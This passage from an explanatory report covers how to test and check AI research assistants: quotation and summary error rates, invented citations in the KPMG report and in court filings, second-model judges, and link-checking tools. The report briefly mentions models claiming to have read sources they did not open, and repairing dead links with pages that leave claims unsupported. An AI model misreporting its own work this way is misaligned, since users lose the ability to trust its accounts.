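| Necessary qualifications left out | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Answerable questions declined | 1 of 90 | 9 of 90 |

Systems A and B both have a combined error rate of 10%, but A is much better at quoting and B is much better at summarising. A journalist looking for exact quotations should choose A, while someone who wants a summary of a medical article should choose B, which also keeps more of the article's qualifications.

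The combined rate also depends on how many quotations and paraphrased claims the questions produce. If the answers had contained 600 quotations and 200 paraphrased claims, A's combined rate would have been 4% and B's 19%, even with each system's error rate on each kind of text unchanged.

Without the correction, the test would understate the difference between A and B in summarising. The judge from the earlier example would fail 21% of A's paraphrased claims and 14% of B's. A's error rate would appear to be one and a half times B's, when it is almost three times B's.

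### Questions without answers, and a human group

A test in which every question has an answer, like the one on medical guidelines, can't show whether a model admits when it has found nothing. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, models were asked for the size of Kings Island, an amusement park in Ohio, and given text that didn't state it. A small Qwen model answered "approximately 100 acres", while the researchers' own model replied that the text didn't mention the size.

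Some of the unanswerable questions should come with a page that fails to load, to test whether the model reports the failure. The evaluator should count declined answerable questions and declined unanswerable questions separately, because a system that declined everything would never misquote anyone. In the example, B recognised more of the unanswerable questions than A, but it declined nine that it could have answered. The evaluator could combine these results into one score by using a penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, as long as it announces the penalty in advance.

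To compare models with people, the evaluator would recruit people who do this kind of work, such as fact-checkers and research librarians. They would get the same questions and saved pages as the models, with a generous time limit, and could copy and paste. Software would record which pages they opened, so that if a person or a model claimed to have read a full report, the evaluator could check the claim in the same way. In a separate round, both groups would answer without the pages, to show how much each depends on them.

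The graders shouldn't know which answers came from people. The evaluator would put all the answers in the same format and remove obvious clues, but keep the wording, since changing it could introduce or remove errors. The graders may still recognise a model's style. Asking them to guess who wrote each answer would show how often they guess correctly, and whether they grade answers more harshly when they think a model wrote them. If a model does the grading, the evaluator should also check its accuracy separately on the human answers, because it may misjudge people's writing more or less often than a model's.

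Models and people should answer each question with instructions that ask either for word-for-word quotations or just for quotations. This would show whether people also tidy up a speaker's words when nobody asks for an exact copy, as some models seem to.

The quoting part of the test would need to be large, because language models and people would probably both make very few errors. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a study would need about 4,700 quotations from each group, and more if the errors cluster in a few answers.

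## What checks does a model need when it works as a research assistant?

A good test measures how often a system makes mistakes over hundreds of answers, but someone who uses a model at work usually has a single answer and needs to find its mistakes before anyone relies on it. Professionals, including some whose job is to check evidence, have often failed to do this.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations. According to the results quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*, five citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 combined a real source with a reworded title or invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

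Most of the citations in KPMG's report led back to something real, and the worse errors were in its claims. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) reports that KPMG credited the airline Emirates with a chatbot called Sara that could rebook passengers by itself. Sara was actually a 2023 assistant that could not change bookings. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, 2026). GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, but Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* says that the Financial Times also verified them.

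Whether the model had web search is unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the errors suggested an unverified AI research tool, but that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the work it did.

GPTZero also found fake footnotes in four reports from PwC Middle East, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an AI-written incident summary.

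### Invented cases in court

Courts keep a better record of such errors because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, runs a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

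The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT, which couldn't yet search the web, and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court challenged them, they went back to ChatGPT to confirm the decisions and submitted copies that it had also written.

For most later cases, nobody can tell whether the model could search the web. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer and found a named tool in only 117. ChatGPT was the most common, but a court order that names ChatGPT doesn't necessarily record whether search was on. About 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. These products usually retrieve real cases, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with retrieval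 still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue a case against a child for something he allegedly did at the age of 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision that doesn't exist. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) notes that the prosecution service had made the same kind of mistake before. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found problems with AI tools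 in at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026.

Penalties vary widely. The lawyers in *Mata* had to pay $5,000. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, including the other side's legal fees, among the 158 American entries in which a lawyer had to pay. One appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their filing. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a penalty and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

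An argument can still be right when some of its citations are invented. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his request.

Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts. He counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. His view is more credible because he develops software for checking references, which gives him a commercial reason to make the problem sound worse.

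However, the decline may disappear as more cases are added to the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each case, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Only about 712 of those were in the database at the end of 2025, so later discoveries raised the total for that period by about a third. A similar rise would bring the third quarter of 2026 to about 500 cases.

### Matching the check to the task

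The right check depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone would notice it. A mistake in a list of web pages to look at does much less harm than a mistake in a court filing.

| Task | Cost of an error | Who would notice | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding leads | A few wasted minutes | The user, on opening the page | Testing the links |
| Collecting quotations | A false statement about a named person | Someone who searches the source | Matching the text, then reading around it |
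| Summarising one document | A wrong idea of the whole document | Someone who has read it | A second model for additions, a person for omissions |
| Writing a report for publication | Bad decisions, and copies of the error elsewhere | Often only someone who knows the subject | All of these, then a person opening every source |

Someone looking for leads will open the pages anyway, so testing the links only saves them from clicking on dead ones. They can tolerate many bad suggestions if a few are good. Missing a useful source is a more serious error, and no check on the model's answer will reveal it. If completeness matters, as it does in a review of medical trials, a person or another system should run a separate search.

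Quotations are best suited to automatic checking. If a system copies passages straight from the source, even a text search is unnecessary. A person still has to check who said the words and what came before and after them.

When a quotation isn't in the source, the claim it supported also needs checking again. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer whose filing contained quotations that didn't exist. The cases were real, but the filing described them inaccurately, and his correction removed the quotation marks while keeping the inaccurate description. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

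When a model summarizes one document, a second model can compare each claim with the text and flag any that are unsupported. The second model is less likely to notice when the summary omits a qualification. A person can check for omitted qualifications by reading only the sections where they usually appear, such as a paper's limitations section. This will miss a qualification in a footnote, so a doctor who plans to change a treatment should read the whole article.

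A report for publication needs all the checks, starting with the ones that take the least work. Software tests the links, searches for the quotations and compares the model's statements about its work with the log. A second model then compares the claims with the pages, and a person opens the sources. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for lawyers.

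| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free lookup tool |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A real case that another court has overturned | A database that tracks later decisions |
| An argument that harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

No check of an answer against its sources would catch the last two mistakes. An overturned court decision still has a working link, can be quoted accurately, and supports the claim. Retracted papers and outdated statistics cause the same problem outside the law. Finding these problems requires searching for what happened after the source was published.

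### How much work can a second model save?

A second model saves time if it finds most of the bad citations and flags few of the good ones. In the legal citation test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 52% of wrong pages and rejected 5% of valid ones. At those rates, if 10 of a report's 40 citations didn't support their claims, it would flag about seven citations, including five of the bad ones. A person who opened only those seven pages would miss the other five bad citations.

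GPT-4o mini, which rejected most of the valid citations in that test, would flag 27 or 28 citations, including about eight of the bad ones. But someone who opened 28 pages at random would find seven bad citations, so this model would hardly help.

The better judge is useful for deciding which pages to open first. But it misses too many errors for a researcher to skip a page because the judge approved the citation, at least in work for publication. Newer models may do better, and errors in legal page numbers differ from unsupported claims on the web, so anyone who relies on a judge should first test it on citations from their own field.

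### What happens when models test their own links

A model can also run some checks before its user sees the answer. Rao and colleagues turned their check for stale and hallucinated addresses into a small program called urlhealth. It classifies an address as stale or hallucinated only if the address returns a "not found" error. Addresses that return any other error, or don't respond, count as unknown.

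The researchers gave three models this tool and web search, then asked them 435 questions written by experts. The models could test their links, replace any that failed and test again.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Unknown | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
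| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

These are large improvements, but the final rates include only links that the tool confirmed as broken. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses in an ordinary browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies here, it would add about two percentage points to the final rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude and about one for Gemini. They also report that 2.4% of the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed were dead or probably invented. The model could have reached its final rate of 0.6% by dropping most of those before finishing, but they don't make clear whether it did.

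GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, gained much less from the tool. It called the tool but often repeated addresses that the tool had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links still failed, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. It is safer to have software test the links after the model has finished and show the user any failures, because the result then doesn't depend on how the model responds to a warning.

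A link test can't show whether the page supports the claim, which is now the bigger problem. Repairing links might even hide some unsupported claims, because a model can replace a dead link with a working page on the same subject and leave the claim unchanged. The experiment didn't measure how often this happened, because the researchers didn't compare the new pages with the claims. They also left quotations and bibliographic details for separate study.

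### Do users open the links?

Most chatbot users probably don't open the sources in an answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a representative British study by the polling company Ipsos, in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine.

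These are stated intentions, and people may click less often than they say. Opening one link also leaves the other claims in an answer unchecked. The study comes from a trade association of online publishers, whose members lose money when readers don't click. The question also didn't cover government pages, which someone might open even if they wouldn't open a news story.

In a 2026 survey in nine countries, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). People who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them, which raises that figure. When asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources.

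For everyday questions, it can be reasonable to accept a quick answer without checking it. An occasional wrong release date for a film does too little harm to justify checking every one. But someone who gets used to accepting answers because they come quickly may do the same at work, where mistakes do more harm.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The best way to measure how well professional reviewers catch errors in model-written reports would be to plant known errors and count how many they find. No such study seems to exist. Real cases are discouraging, but most involve errors that reviewers missed, because the errors they catch rarely become public.

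In the English prosecution, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after her colleague had written down the invented case three times. The child's lawyers discovered the error more than five months later, when they received the record. The KPMG report was public for more than seven months before GPTZero published its investigation. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that, according to GPTZero, the conference's reviewers accepted papers containing more than 100 hallucinated citations in total. Zhao and colleagues traced hallucinated references from earlier versions of papers and found that journal publication removed only a small share of them.

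In several of these cases, the people who found the errors had a reason to look for them. The child's lawyers wanted to challenge the decision, and the companies in the KPMG report knew what their own products could do. A reviewer inside the organisation usually has less motive and less time. An editor could ask a colleague to read a report as an opponent would, looking for its weakest citation rather than deciding whether to approve it.

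### The arithmetic of spot checks

Someone without time to open every source may decide to check a few. Suppose a report has 40 citations, two of them are bad, and a reviewer opens 10 at random. The chance that the first bad citation is among the 30 left unopened is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 29/39. The chance of missing both is therefore

(30/40) × (29/39) = 0.56

More than half the time, the reviewer will find nothing wrong. This assumes they recognise every bad citation they open, so in practice it will happen even more often.

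| Citations opened | Finds neither | Finds one | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The reviewer would have to open 31 of the 40 pages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two. Opening the other nine would take little extra work.

Spot checks are much better at detecting a report with many bad citations. A reviewer who opens 10 of the 40 citations will find at least one bad one 96% of the time if 10 of the 40 are bad, which is close to the best model's rate in the test by Onweller and colleagues. A reviewer who finds one should check the rest, since bad citations tend to cluster. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a report with nine bad citations would still pass about one time in 20.

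If the report's conclusion depends on five of the 40 citations, the reviewer should check those five first, then any that a second model has flagged. Checking a random sample of the rest would then roughly show how many errors are left.

### Is the checking worth the trouble?

The argument for using models is that they search quickly and widely, and that many of their mistakes are easy to check. A person can open a link in seconds, and software can check a quotation even faster. Suppose a model takes 15 minutes to write a report with 40 citations, and a person takes three minutes to check each one. The whole job takes a little over two hours. If a person would need a day to do the same research, the model saves most of the day even when someone checks every citation. Human researchers also cite sources that don't support their claims, so a checked draft from a model could be more reliable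 than an unchecked one from a person.

Using a model saves less time when the sources are long or technical. If a report cites 40 court judgments that each take half an hour to read, checking them takes 20 hours. A lawyer who had done the research would already have read many of those judgments and would know which ones mattered.

Plausible errors also make checking harder than one would expect from the arithmetic. A bad citation from a model usually leads to a real page on the right subject, so the reviewer has to read closely to notice that one detail is missing. After 30 good citations, it is hard to keep reading closely. Splitting the list between two people would help. So would having the reviewer copy out the sentence that supports each claim, since they would then notice if the page had no such sentence.

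Restraint also matters because many people use the same few models. A human researcher's misreading of a page usually goes into one report, but a popular model that tends to misread the page may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, and a second copy of the model may approve it. Published errors can also become sources for later answers. According to InternetUA, false claims from the KPMG report had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone who checked those claims with either chatbot might have taken the repetition as confirmation, while a call to Emirates would have settled what Sara could do.

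There is a strong case for using a model to find leads and quotations, because the checks take little effort and catch most errors. For a published report, the case depends on whether someone will open every source. If nobody has time to do that, a shorter report with 10 checked citations is safer than one with 40 unchecked citations.
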